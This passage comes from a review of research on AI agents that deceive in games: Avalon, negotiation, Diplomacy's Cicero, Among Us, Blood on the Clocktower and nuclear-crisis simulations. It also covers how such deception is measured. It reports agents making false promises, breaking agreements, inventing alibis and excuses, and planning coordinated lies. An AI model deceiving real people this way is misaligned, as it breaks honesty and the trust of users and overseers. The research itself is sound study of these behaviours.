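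Under this formula, red's average bonus could not exceed zero if observers knew its policy exactly, because the average of log ρ over red's own actions is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never negative. The losses from moves that give red away would equal or exceed the gains from misleading ones. Suppose that red starts visiting trees habitually and takes the step with probability 0.6, as green does. Once the observer knows this, the sum is 0.3, ρ is 2, and the bonus for the step falls from 0.69 to −0.69. As with Ahmadi and colleagues' deception bonus, the average can be positive only if the opponent's model of the player is wrong.

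### What the reward achieved

Aitchison and colleagues trained eight sets of agents, each from a different random starting point, and divided them into two groups of four. In one group, no agent received the bonus. In the other, red received it with a weight of 0.5. At that weight, the bonus made up about a quarter of red's total reward in early tests. At regular intervals, each set played against opponents from all eight sets.

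| At the end of training | No bonus | Bonus for red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red's average score | −8.71 | −7.21 |
| Average probability that blue gave to players' true roles | 0.707 | 0.617 |

Aitchison and colleagues report scores rather than win rates. Red scores 10 if the general dies, 5 if time runs out and −10 if blue rescues him. The average scores imply that red prevented the rescue in roughly 6–9% of games without the bonus and 14–19% with it. This is an improvement, but red still lost more than four games out of five, and the difference appeared only at the end of training.

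The effect on beliefs looks larger. Aitchison and colleagues calculate that a blue player who knew only the team sizes would have scored 0.659, and they conclude that the deceptive red players left blue worse informed than if it had observed nothing. The data do not establish this, because the 95% confidence interval for blue's actual score, 0.617 ± 0.08, includes 0.659. Blue's predictions also come from the second network, which blue's policy does not use to choose moves. Misleading that network need not change how blue plays, which may help explain why red gained so little.

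Red did not learn to deceive without the bonus, although the poker and Stratego programs bluffed without such a reward. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception was either less valuable to red than they had expected or too difficult to learn. Green, however, became steadily more deceptive without any bonus. The researchers suspect that red's imitation of green made blue hostile to green, so green had to hide its role to survive. The tree example shows how this could happen. Once red visits trees as often as green does, a step towards a tree doubles the observer's suspicion that the soldier is red, even if the soldier is green.

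### A deceiver that simulates its target

*Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) sets out a deceiver's reasoning in logic instead of training an agent to deceive. The deceiver, Donald, intends his target, Ivan, to believe something that Donald considers false, and has a further goal in doing so. Donald must also have a model of Ivan's mind. If Ivan reached the false belief without Donald having reasoned about it, the paper would not count the exchange as deceptive.

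In their example, Donald sells cars. Ivan asks whether a certain car is safe, and Donald believes that it isn't. Donald also believes that Ivan will conclude he should buy the car if he thinks it is safe. Donald then reasons in three steps:

1. He simulates Ivan's response to each answer. "Not safe" gives Ivan no reason to buy, while "safe" leads Ivan to the conclusion that Donald wants.
2. He estimates the chance that the lie will work by multiplying Ivan's trust in him, his own skill at communicating and his confidence in his model of Ivan. If each is 0.8, the estimate is about 0.51.
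3. He compares the estimate with a threshold. A reckless Donald lies if it is at least 0.25, and a cautious one only if it is at least 0.75.

Ivan has a threshold too. If he is sceptical, he believes Donald only when his trust is at least 0.75, and otherwise believes the opposite of what Donald says. With trust at 0.8, a reckless Donald lies and even a sceptical Ivan decides to buy.

Now lower Ivan's trust to 0.4. The estimate falls to about 0.26, which is still enough for a reckless Donald.

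| Donald | What he tells Ivan | What a sceptical Ivan believes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reckless | "Safe" | Not safe | Ivan doesn't buy |
| Cautious | "Not safe" | Safe | Ivan buys |

The honest Donald gets the sale. Sarkadi and colleagues call this "unintended deception" and regard it as their most important result, because it shows that scepticism can harm the sceptic. By their own definition it isn't deception, since Donald had given up trying to deceive. The result also depends on a strong assumption about distrust. A buyer who doesn't trust a dealer usually ignores what the dealer says or gets the car inspected. If Ivan did either, the cautious Donald's honesty would not mislead him.

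Donald misses this outcome because his simulation assumes that Ivan believes whatever he hears. Trust affects only Donald's estimate of success, so he never works out what a distrustful Ivan would conclude from the truth. To exploit Ivan's distrust with a double bluff, Donald would need a higher order of theory of mind, which the model leaves out. Sarkadi and colleagues set the values for trust, skill and confidence themselves. They implemented the model in an agent programming language and worked through every combination of profiles, but did not test whether people respond as Ivan does.

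### DeepRole's deductions in Avalon

In *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) present DeepRole, a program that hides its role without receiving a bonus for doing so. DeepRole plays five-player Avalon, in which three players belong to the Resistance and two are Spies. The Spies know each other, and one Resistance player, Merlin, also knows who they are.

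In each round, a player proposes a team of two or three for a mission, and everybody votes openly on the proposal. If a majority approves, the team members secretly vote for the mission to succeed or fail. Resistance players must vote for success, and a single vote for failure makes the mission fail. Everybody learns the number of votes for failure, but not who cast them. The Spies win if three missions fail. If three succeed, the Resistance wins unless a Spy called the Assassin then identifies Merlin. Merlin therefore has to guide the others without appearing to know too much.

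There are ten possible pairs of Spies, three possible Merlins for each pair and two possible Assassins, so 60 assignments of roles. DeepRole keeps a probability for each. Starting from equal probabilities, it sets

probability of an assignment ∝ the product, over all players, of the probability that each would have acted as they did in that role,

and then sets the probability to zero if the assignment contradicts what has happened. Suppose that players 1 and 2 go on a mission and it fails. At least one of them must be a Spy. This rules out the three pairs of Spies among the other players, and with them 18 of the 60 assignments. If the players' behaviour revealed nothing more, the probability that player 1 is a Spy would rise from 4/10 to 4/7. Without this deduction, the program would go on giving some probability to assignments in which both are innocent, because it calculates each player's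 probability separately.

DeepRole chooses its actions with CFR, as the poker programs do, and uses neural networks to estimate the value of positions too far ahead to search. It learned only through self-play, with payoffs based only on wins and losses. DeepRole can also use the 60 probabilities to judge how its own actions will look, since any player who knew the strategies could calculate the same numbers from the public moves. Like Harsanyi's solution, this avoids nesting one player's beliefs inside another's. A Merlin who approved only teams without Spies would soon stand out, and the Assassin would win at the end, so the payoffs discourage such play.

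Serrino and colleagues describe a recorded game in which DeepRole played Merlin, who is told which players are Spies. It voted against teams with no Spies on them, apparently to seem ignorant, which exasperated a human teammate who had worked out who the Spies were. In another game, a human Merlin kept proposing teams without Spies, and DeepRole, playing the Assassin, identified that player as Merlin. Both games were selected, so they do not show how often DeepRole feigns ignorance.

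DeepRole played on a website where people knew which players were programs. The people could chat, but DeepRole neither read nor wrote messages. When it joined four people, its side won 60.0% of 80 games, compared with 48.1% for human players in the same position. The standard error for DeepRole was 5.5 percentage points, so the evidence for an overall advantage is fairly good. DeepRole also did better than people in each role, but those differences are less certain because it played only 43 games as a Spy and 37 for the Resistance.

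### What each approach assumes about its target

All three approaches need some account of how other players interpret what they see or hear, and each obtains it differently.

| | Red with the bonus | Donald | DeepRole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it represents | What each observer believes about red's role, during training | What Ivan would infer, and how far he trusts Donald | Probabilities for all 60 role assignments |
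| What it assumes about others | They update roughly by Bayes' rule and resemble its training partners | They believe the answer they hear | They play roughly the strategies that CFR calculates |
| What can go wrong | New observers may see through the disguise | A lie can backfire, and the truth can mislead | It can suspect the wrong players |

Aitchison and colleagues tested red only against agents that had learned by the same method, so their results don't show whether its disguise would work on people, who might interpret a visit to a tree differently. DeepRole did face people, and its probabilities showed its errors. When it played for the Resistance with four people, it quickly identified the true Spies in games where three missions succeeded, but often didn't in games where three missions failed. One possible reason is that human Spies don't behave as DeepRole expects, though its teammates'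 mistakes could also have lost some of these games.

The approaches also differ in how much they depend on the other side being mistaken. Donald's lie works only if Ivan wrongly trusts him, and red can't earn a positive average bonus from observers who know its policy. But a Merlin who sometimes rejects a good team can stay hard to identify even if the Assassin knows how often Merlins do this, because other Resistance players reject good teams too. In this respect the pretence resembles an equilibrium bluff, which is probably why ordinary payoffs were enough to produce it. However, CFR's guarantee doesn't cover five-player games, so an Assassin who studied the program for long enough might find a pattern in its rejections.

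## Deception in words in negotiation, Diplomacy and hidden-role games

DeepRole played Avalon without reading or writing messages, so it could mislead people only through its proposals and votes. Observers have to infer what a vote or a bet implies, because it fits several roles or hands. Language gives a deceiver more options, such as stating a specific falsehood, promising a future action, or reporting what somebody else supposedly said in private.

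Other players can also check what someone says. If a player promises to support an ally's attack and then doesn't, the ally can see that the promise was broken, and two players who were told different stories can compare them. Sending a false message uses up nothing in the game, but it can later lose the sender an ally. A poker bluff is harder to check because it contradicts nothing and the cards usually stay hidden after a fold.

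### A negotiator that asked for worthless books

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook (2017) trained agents to bargain in English. Two players had to divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each player had private values for the items, which added up to 10 points, and neither scored if they failed to agree.

The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It wrote fluently but gave in too easily. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the agent practised against a fixed copy of the imitator and received its score as a reward. They also added a planning method called rollouts, which has three steps:

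1. The network proposes ten possible messages.
2. For each one, it simulates the rest of the conversation five times, writing both sides.
3. It sends the message with the highest average score.

People in the training data were mostly honest, so a model trained only to imitate them seldom writes anything misleading. A model that uses rollouts to choose messages by their expected score can select an unlikely message, including a misleading one, if it is expected to score well.

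In one negotiation with a person, the two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing. The agent first offered the ball in return for everything else. When the person refused, the agent asked for only the hats, and the person accepted. The agent scored the maximum of 10 and the person scored 6. Lewis and colleagues describe this as feigning interest in the books to "compromise" later, and conclude that their agents "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to.

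The agent never said anything false, since it asked for the books without claiming to value them, but its request was misleading if the person took it as a sign of interest. Lewis and colleagues report numerous such cases but give no count. They also don't compare the trained agents with the imitator or with people, who may open with inflated demands just as often. The evidence that training for reward caused the behaviour is therefore weak, although rollouts could produce it.

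Hard bargaining also worked much better on the simulated partner than on people. The trained agent in the table uses both reinforcement learning and rollouts.

| Agent and partner | Agent's average score | Partner's average score | Deals reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitator with people | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Trained agent with people | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |
| Trained agent with the imitator | 8.3 | 4.2 | 94.4% |

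The trained agent outscored the people it negotiated with but earned no more than the imitator had, because many of them would rather get nothing than give in. It also often began messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a new demand. In the training data, these phrases usually came at the end of a negotiation, so the simulated partner was likely to accept, but real people found the habit frustrating.

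### How Cicero's plans shaped its messages

In Diplomacy, seven players command the European powers just before the First World War. They negotiate privately in pairs, then all reveal their moves at once. Agreements are valuable because a unit can support another player's unit, but none is binding, as Meta notes in its introduction to the game.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a Meta program that combines a language model with a planner. The planner gives the language model an "intent", a set of planned moves for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. The language model learned from messages in about 40,000 human games, and the team had to label each message with the intent behind it. They couldn't simply use the moves players went on to make, because some players had lied, so they trained a labelling model on a "truthful"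 subset of the data. This subset excluded cases where a lie detector flagged a player as lying about their orders. The language model then learned to write messages that matched the intent it received.

During a game, Cicero works as follows:

1. The planner predicts what every other player will do, given the board and the conversations so far.
2. It chooses Cicero's best move in reply.
3. This move becomes Cicero's half of the intent. For the other half, the planner looks at the moves the partner might plausibly make and picks the one that helps Cicero most.
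4. The language model writes messages to fit the intent. Filters discard nonsense, messages that contradict the intent, and messages that would make Cicero's planned move less valuable.
5. The planner recalculates whenever Cicero sends or receives a message. When time runs out, Cicero plays its latest plan.

For the first step, the planner assumes that each player chooses a policy π to maximise

u(π) − λD(π, τ),

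where u is the player's expected result, τ is what a person would probably do after that conversation, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. With a large λ, the planner expects people to act as people usually do after such a conversation. With a small λ, it expects them to do whatever pays. Cicero used a smaller λ for choosing its own move than for predicting other people's, so what it had said constrained it less than it expected their words to constrain them.

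Telling a partner the move it really intended to make helped Cicero coordinate but risked revealing an attack. Bakhtin and colleagues call the result "largely honest and helpful". Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy professional who worked on the project, said Cicero performed better when it didn't lie, according to Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*. The article explains that skilled players rely on honesty because alliances allow more complex long-term plans.

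Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who didn't know that one of the players was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

Cicero can break a sincere promise because it recalculates its plan. Suppose it plays France, plans to withdraw its fleet from the English Channel, and tells England so. Germany then proposes a joint attack on England. The planner runs again and now rates attacking higher than withdrawing, so Cicero attacks. Bakhtin and colleagues describe no step that would make Cicero warn England of the change, and the filter against messages that would hurt Cicero's position would tend to block such a warning.

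### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

In *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues read transcripts of Cicero's games and concluded that it was "an expert liar". In their main example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because Cicero planned the betrayal before making its promise to England.

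They also found that Cicero broke agreements. It agreed on a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. Playing Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement, and when the Russian player asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. In another game, a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

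In a Reddit discussion in December 2022, members of the Cicero team, posting as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero might change its mind about a move it had discussed but did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Goff added that it had only "lied" by accident. The team could see that Cicero's messages matched its plans when it sent them and that the plans changed later.

Replanning explains the demilitarised zone and the attack on Russia well, but it fits the North Sea case less well, since the plan with Germany came first. Cicero could also have promised to defend England with no plan either to keep the promise or to break it. Its planner supplied intended moves only for the current turn, and a model that imitated people supplied those for later turns, so the promise could have been one that people typically make. In that case, both "premeditated" and the claim that Cicero meant what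 it said would be too strong. The plans behind the individual messages could settle the question. Goff appealed to those plans, whereas Park and colleagues relied on transcripts. Bakhtin and colleagues also acknowledge that Cicero did not consider how its messages would affect relationships over the rest of the game, which makes a scheme over several turns less likely.

Cicero's message about a girlfriend has a simpler explanation. Its intents describe only moves in the game, so nothing tied its small talk to the facts, and people often give such excuses.

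Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Meta's team denied any intention to mislead, which Park and colleagues' definition of deception doesn't require.

### Suspected more often, caught less often

*AI Deception* relies on selected examples, which cannot show whether Cicero broke promises more often than people do. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in 24 new games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats. The human players knew they would face a program. They marked every message they sent as true, false or neutral, and every message they received as true or false. Software translated promises into moves and counted a promise as broken if the promised move was not among the sender's final orders.

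| Sender and recipient | Messages that broke a commitment | Messages the recipient took for a lie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cicero to people | 0.76% | 14.4% |
| People to people | 1.5% | 7.1% |

Cicero broke its word half as often as people did, yet people suspected it twice as often. They also lied to it more, sending it 273 of the 318 messages they marked as their own lies. Their suspicions were a poor guide to the truth, since they correctly identified only five of the 45 lies they told each other.

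These results support Meta's claim that Cicero was largely honest by the standards of the game. But only half of the broken commitments the software reported were real, so the exact rates are doubtful. The software also compared individual moves, so it could miss a false promise of alliance, and it might well have missed the North Sea promise.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but its messages were apparently not the reason. Its suggestions changed people's planned moves 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions from other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, some of which could exchange messages. Even the most useful kind of communication added only about 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the game), an effect too small to distinguish from zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Cicero's victories are therefore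 weak evidence about whether honesty or lying helps a player win.

### Evasion and lies in Among Us

Cicero needed a separate planner and training on human games, but current language models can play from a written description of the rules, with the same model choosing the moves and writing the messages. In Among Us, most players are crewmates, who win by completing tasks or by voting out all the impostors. The impostors kill crewmates, preferably without witnesses, and win once crewmates no longer outnumber them. When somebody reports a body, the players discuss it and vote on whom to eject.

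In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Milkowski and Weninger ran 1,100 text games, each with four to eight players, between copies of Llama 3.2, Meta's 2024 model. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), Ahn, Kim and colleagues built a three-dimensional version in Minecraft, with two impostors among eight players. Their agents were vision-language models, which interpret images as well as text. Besides talking at meetings, these agents could follow a victim or pretend to do a task. Both studies used another AI model to classify deceptive remarks and got opposite results. The Minecraft figures below come from 192 games between agents running on GPT-4.1-mini or Qwen3.6-27B.

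| Type of deceptive remark | Milkowski and Weninger | Ahn and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falsehood | 2.2% | 92% |
| Equivocation | 91.2% | 1% |
| Concealment | 0.7% | 7% |
| Unclassified | 6.0% | – |

In a typical equivocation, an agent said it had been near the storage room but hadn't really seen anything. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training penalises outright falsehoods and leaves vagueness as the less risky choice. Another explanation is that the agents had few occasions to lie, because about 98% of what they said consisted of directives, such as proposals to check a room together, which are neither true nor false.

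Ahn and colleagues' impostors fabricated alibis, accused innocent players and backed up each other's stories. Half of the impostor set-ups in these games included worked examples of deceptive tactics, which probably encouraged lying. But falsehoods also far outnumbered equivocations in further games whose instructions gave only the rules and the player's role. Ahn and colleagues also count hedged remarks as concealment, while Milkowski and Weninger would probably call them equivocation. Reclassifying these remarks would not remove the contrast between the two studies.

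Neither study found that misleading talk reliably won games. In Milkowski and Weninger's data, none of the three types of deception predicted the winner. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, and they interpret this as a response to suspicion. Part of the increase may arise because games with more ejections tend to have more meetings, and so more talk of every kind.

Ahn and colleagues identified 23 deceptive acts, 11 of them non-verbal, and found that non-verbal acts were most strongly associated with winning. Killing when nobody was watching had a correlation of 0.43 with an impostor victory, compared with 0.41 for fleeing afterwards and almost exactly zero for inventing an alibi. However, impostors win by killing crewmates, so an unobserved kill helps them directly, whatever the other players believe. Pretending to do a task is a clearer case of deception, and its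 correlation with winning was slightly negative.

Pretending to do tasks looked more important when Ahn and colleagues compared twelve models over 1,152 games, with the three most successful impostor models doing it 6.6 times as often per game as the three least successful. That difference comes from only six models, so it could easily reflect something else about them. Ahn and colleagues also accept that some of the behaviour they label deceptive may simply be competent play.

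### Announcing one action and choosing another

Both Among Us studies relied on a classifier to identify deceptive remarks. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) instead built the comparison between words and actions into the rules. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's action, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides acted simultaneously. Because the model chose its signal and action together, a mismatch between them could not come from a later change of plan, as it could with Cicero.

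The models' signals matched their actions about 70% of the time. Claude and GPT-5.2 were consistent in 72–75% of cases and Gemini in only 50%. At low levels of escalation, Claude's signals and actions matched 84% of the time, but once nuclear weapons were involved, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced.

Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust in order to exploit it, like the pool shark's. That may be right, but Claude could also have been honest early on because it had little to hide. In the private reasoning that Payne quotes, Claude says it escalated because its position was catastrophic, but doesn't say it had been honest earlier in order to build trust it could later exploit.

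In Payne's most striking example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini play a game with a fixed deadline. On Payne's escalation scale, which the models did not see, tactical nuclear strikes begin at 450 and all-out nuclear war is 1,000.

| Turn | GPT-5.2's signal | GPT-5.2's action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | 175 | 175 |
| 18 | 350 | 80 |
| 19 | 725 | 725, which a simulated accident raised to 1,000 |

Gemini had noticed that GPT-5.2 often failed to carry out its threats, so it predicted that GPT-5.2 would again stay below the nuclear threshold, and it lost. Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "weaponized" its reputation for restraint. On the last turn, however, GPT-5.2 did exactly what it had announced. Gemini's mistake came from the earlier empty threats, and the quoted reasoning does not show that GPT-5.2 made them to mislead Gemini.

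Unreliable signals did not consistently lead to wins. Gemini won four of its 12 games against the other models, while GPT-5.2 won six and Claude won eight. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of the six with one, so the situation mattered at least as much as any general style of signalling.

### A conspiracy in Blood on the Clocktower

The best recent example of coordinated lying comes from Blood on the Clocktower, a more elaborate relative of Werewolf. The evil players know who their teammates are, and their leader, the Demon, kills someone each night. The good team wins if it votes to execute the Demon. Each player's role has a special power, and many of these powers reveal information about other players. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) reports 386 games, each between a good team of copies of one model and an evil team of copies of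 another.

In one game, GPT-6 Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. Harper was the Demon and Alex was one of its teammates.

1. Harper claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that receives clues about who is evil.
2. Alex's role, the Baron, helped the evil team even if Alex died. In a private message, Alex therefore suggested that Harper accuse Alex. Alex pointed out that a good player with the role of Undertaker, who learns the roles of executed players, might then confirm the accusation.
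3. Harper accused Alex, and the good team voted to execute Alex.
4. The real Undertaker announced that Alex had been the Baron and concluded that Harper's information was genuine.
5. Harper became the most trusted player at the table and went on killing until the evil team won.

Alex's sacrifice resembles the werewolf Wanda's vote against her teammate Clara, but Alex planned further ahead. Wanda had to anticipate what Victor would infer from her vote, while Alex anticipated that an honest player would check the accusation and tell everyone it was true. The only falsehood was Harper's claim about its role, and the good team had no independent evidence about that role. Checking what people say normally protects listeners, but here it made the lie more convincing.

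In another of Patel's games, an evil player set up a false test in advance. Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team against Claude Opus 4.6, and the good players were about to execute the real Demon. One of the Demon's teammates could take over the role if the Demon died, which would keep the game going. She joined the accusations and proposed that, if the game continued after the execution, the village should next execute the player who claimed to be the Saint. The claim was true, and executing the Saint would have won the game for the evil team immediately. The Saint, who expected the game to end with the first execution, accepted the proposal as fair.

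Patel also measured how quickly models had improved. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was rated about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which means it would be expected to win about 92% of games between them. A single rating doesn't separate skill at lying from skill at catching liars or following complicated rules. Patel chose the two games because they were impressive, so they show what these models can do but not how often they do it.

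### Why the results disagree

Milkowski and Weninger's agents were evasive to little effect, whereas Patel's planned a deception around evidence they expected the other side to collect. Llama 3.2 is about two years older than GPT-6 Astra, and a model needs considerable general ability to keep a false story consistent over several days of play. In the Minecraft games, where models played under the same rules, Gemini 3 Flash won 70.8% of its games as an impostor, compared with 46.9% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the models that did well as impostors also tended to do well as crewmates (correlation 0.71), so newer models may be better players generally without being especially good at deception.

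The games also differ in how much players can achieve by talking. In Blood on the Clocktower, the good team has to identify the Demon and agree on an execution, so a trusted liar has a great advantage. In Among Us, crewmates can win without identifying anyone. They won 105 of Ahn and colleagues' first 192 games, 98 by finishing their tasks and seven by voting out the impostors. An alibi could help an impostor avoid ejection but could not stop the crewmates from finishing their tasks. In Diplomacy, a strong planner can win even when its messages hardly matter, as Cicero did against copies of itself.

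Whether a lie works also depends on the listener. When Ahn and colleagues changed only how the crewmates remembered events and planned their actions, the win rate of GPT-4.1-mini impostors fell from 60% to 25%. With Qwen3.6-27B on both sides, the same change raised the impostors' win rate from 44% to 52%. All of Milkowski and Weninger's impostors faced copies of the same model, which may not have noticed a clever lie or may have been fooled without one.

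The four studies from 2026 tested models only against other models, so their win rates don't show how well the same tactics would work on people, who may react differently. Lewis and colleagues tested their trained agent against both, and it reached far fewer deals with people than with models.

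## How deception in play is measured, and what the measures miss

Suppose that an impostor in Among Us, Orange, has killed Green in the electrical room. At the meeting that follows, players make remarks of four kinds:

- Role-play: Orange frets about the killer, as the part requires, without stating anything false.
- Error: Blue, a crewmate, reports having just seen Green in Storage, but has mixed up Green and Lime.
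- Equivocation: Orange says truthfully that nothing looked wrong in Storage.
- Lying: Orange claims to have just seen Green in Storage.

Researchers have tried to measure deception by looking at who wins, what players say, what listeners conclude, how players talk and what happens inside the model. Most of these measures fail to distinguish at least two of the four remarks from each other.

### Who wins

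Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, turned results into a rating called Deception Elo, after the system that ranks chess players. They ran 2,054 text games among 18 language models, with two impostors and five crewmates in each. The models received the rules but no examples of deceptive play. Every model starts at 1500. If an impostor has rating R<sub>i</sub> and the crewmates have an average rating of R<sub>c</sub>, the impostor's expected score is

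E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>c</sub> − R<sub>i</sub>)/400</sup>).

After the game, the impostor's rating changes by 32(S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An impostor who beats equally rated crewmates therefore gains 16 points. Crewmates receive a Detection Elo in the same way.

The rating depends on the opponents as well as the impostor. In this invented example, one impostor tells the same lies to three crews. The last column gives the rating at which the impostor's expected and actual results match.

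| Crew | Crew's rating | Games the impostor wins | Impostor's rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good detectors | 1500 | 50% | 1500 |
| Weak detectors with too high a rating | 1500 | 75% | 1691 |
| Weak detectors with an accurate rating | 1309 | 75% | 1500 |

The impostor gains 191 points from the weak detectors without lying any better, and loses them once the crew's rating is accurate. The error can persist if a benchmark gives each model one rating for both roles, as the Blood on the Clocktower benchmark did. A model that lies well but detects badly will then be overrated as a detector, and any opponent that fools it will get too much credit. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* avoids this by rating seven models separately as wolf and as villager.

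Ratings also depend on which opponents are in the pool. *Re-Evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* shows that redundant data can bias Elo ratings. For example, if an impostor's main trick works on only one family of models, adding ten near-copies of those models to the pool will raise the impostor's rating. Elo ratings also can't show whether every crew in the pool is weak, because they only compare players with one another. Exploitability in poker has a fixed zero, but it doesn't measure bluffing either, since the first player in Kuhn poker can have zero exploitability without ever bluffing.

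Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform on which AI models compete at games, added Werewolf and poker in February 2026. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in Werewolf on 22 January 2026. Models play as both villagers and werewolves, but Kelly credits the two leaders with noticing when a player's claims don't match their votes, which is mainly a villager's skill. Their ranking is therefore not evidence that they lie well.

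In the poker contest, models play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, and their results reflect folding, calling and judging the odds as well as bluffing. Counting bluffs separately would require a rule for which bets count as bluffs. In the Leduc Hold'em study, the choice of rule determined which agent's bluffs appeared to succeed more often.

Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether impostors' Elo ratings measure deception. The study covered 21 models and more than 8,700 games of Among Us, and had players report their beliefs at fixed points during meetings. Mirakhor used these reports to calculate how well crewmates detected impostors and how effectively impostors deceived them. When different models played each other, a model's rating as a crewmate correlated at 0.81 with its skill at detection. Its rating as an impostor correlated at only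 0.22 with its skill at deception, and at 0.47 with a measure of survival. Two other rating systems did no better, so Elo's formula doesn't explain the weak correlation with deception. Impostors can also win by killing efficiently, and ratings based on game results don't separate those wins from wins achieved through deception.

Mirakhor's findings cast doubt on one of Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's main conclusions, that progress at the frontier favours deception over detection. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso based this on their finding that reasoning models stood out more as impostors than as crewmates, but Mirakhor found that larger open models were better at detection and no better at deception. Mirakhor's measure is more direct because it uses beliefs instead of wins. The design of the earlier study may also have narrowed the differences between models' detection ratings. Each game mixed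 models at random, and a crewmate had four partners while an impostor had one, so a good detector's result depended mostly on its teammates.

### What players state

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) examined individual statements in 100 games of Werewolf between language models. Each game had four Villagers, two Werewolves, a Seer who learns one player's role each night, and a Doctor who can protect one player each night. After every statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, the type of deception (omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication) and the reason for it. The other players recorded whether they thought the statement was deceptive and how suspicious they were, on a scale from 0 to 1.

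Speakers labelled their own statements, and the researchers did not check the labels against the game record. Self-labelling is in principle a good way to distinguish a lie from a mistake, since the difference lies in what the speaker believes, but here the labels barely distinguished the roles. In the breakdown by role, Werewolves marked 56 of their 74 statements as deceptive (76%), and Villagers marked 107 of their 150 (71%), although they had no secret role to protect. Agarwal and colleagues explain that Villagers counted hedging and cautious omissions as deceptive. The overall rate is also uncertain. The abstract gives a deception rate of 31% of turns for Werewolves, the results give 69.4% as the share of all statements that speakers marked as deceptive, and the counts by type imply 40%.

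The detection figures can also mislead. When a player flagged a statement as deceptive, the speaker had also labelled it deceptive 71–73% of the time. But speakers had labelled about 72% of the statements in this comparison as deceptive, so a player who flagged statements at random would have done about as well. A better measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive statement gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. The players' scores had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

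Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *QUACK*, checked statements against the game record instead. Their game resembles Among Us. Five Geese carry out tasks in a building with ten rooms, and one Duck tries to kill them. The checking has three steps:

1. A language model divides each remark at a meeting into separate claims about where somebody was, whom the speaker saw, what somebody was doing, whom the speaker suspects and whom the speaker vouches for.
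2. A program works out from the game's log which room each player was in at every moment.
3. The program marks each claim as true, false, right except for the room, true only briefly, or unverifiable.

A person who reviewed 200 of the claims found an error in only one. The study covered 270 games between three models.

| Model | Wins as Geese | False claims about locations and sightings, as Geese | Wins as Duck | False claims of any kind, as Duck |
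| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.4% | 11.5% | 13.3% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.1% | 17.3% | 32.2% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | 16.4% | 27.8% | 22.0% |

GPT-5.5 won most often as the Geese, although Claude made fewer false claims in that role. Fewer than half of all accusations named the Duck. About 45% of accusations were based on something the accuser had seen, 43% followed another player's accusation, and the remaining 11.5% had neither basis.

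Averaged over all settings, 15.1% of the Geese's checkable claims about locations and sightings were false, compared with 22.1% of the Duck's checkable claims of any kind. Yuan and colleagues label these false claims by the speaker's role, calling the Geese's hallucinations and the Duck's deception. A Goose in one game and a Duck in another each reported seeing a player who was already dead. The log is enough to establish that both claims were false, but not that only the Duck was lying. Ducks presumably misremember things too, so some of their false claims are probably mistakes.

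Yuan and colleagues also describe the Ducks' lies as crude, because only 1.3% of their false claims were near misses. However, only a claim about duration can count as a near miss, such as saying one was in a room "the whole time" after a brief visit. A true but misleading remark counts as true, and a vague one may be unverifiable. Milkowski and Weninger's impostors, who mostly equivocated, would have looked almost honest under this system. The other players also don't have the log, so a lie it flatly contradicts may still be safe to tell.

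The players ejected the Duck after 75.2% of the meetings in which it told a checkable lie. Somebody may have witnessed the murder, so an ejection doesn't show that the players caught the lie.

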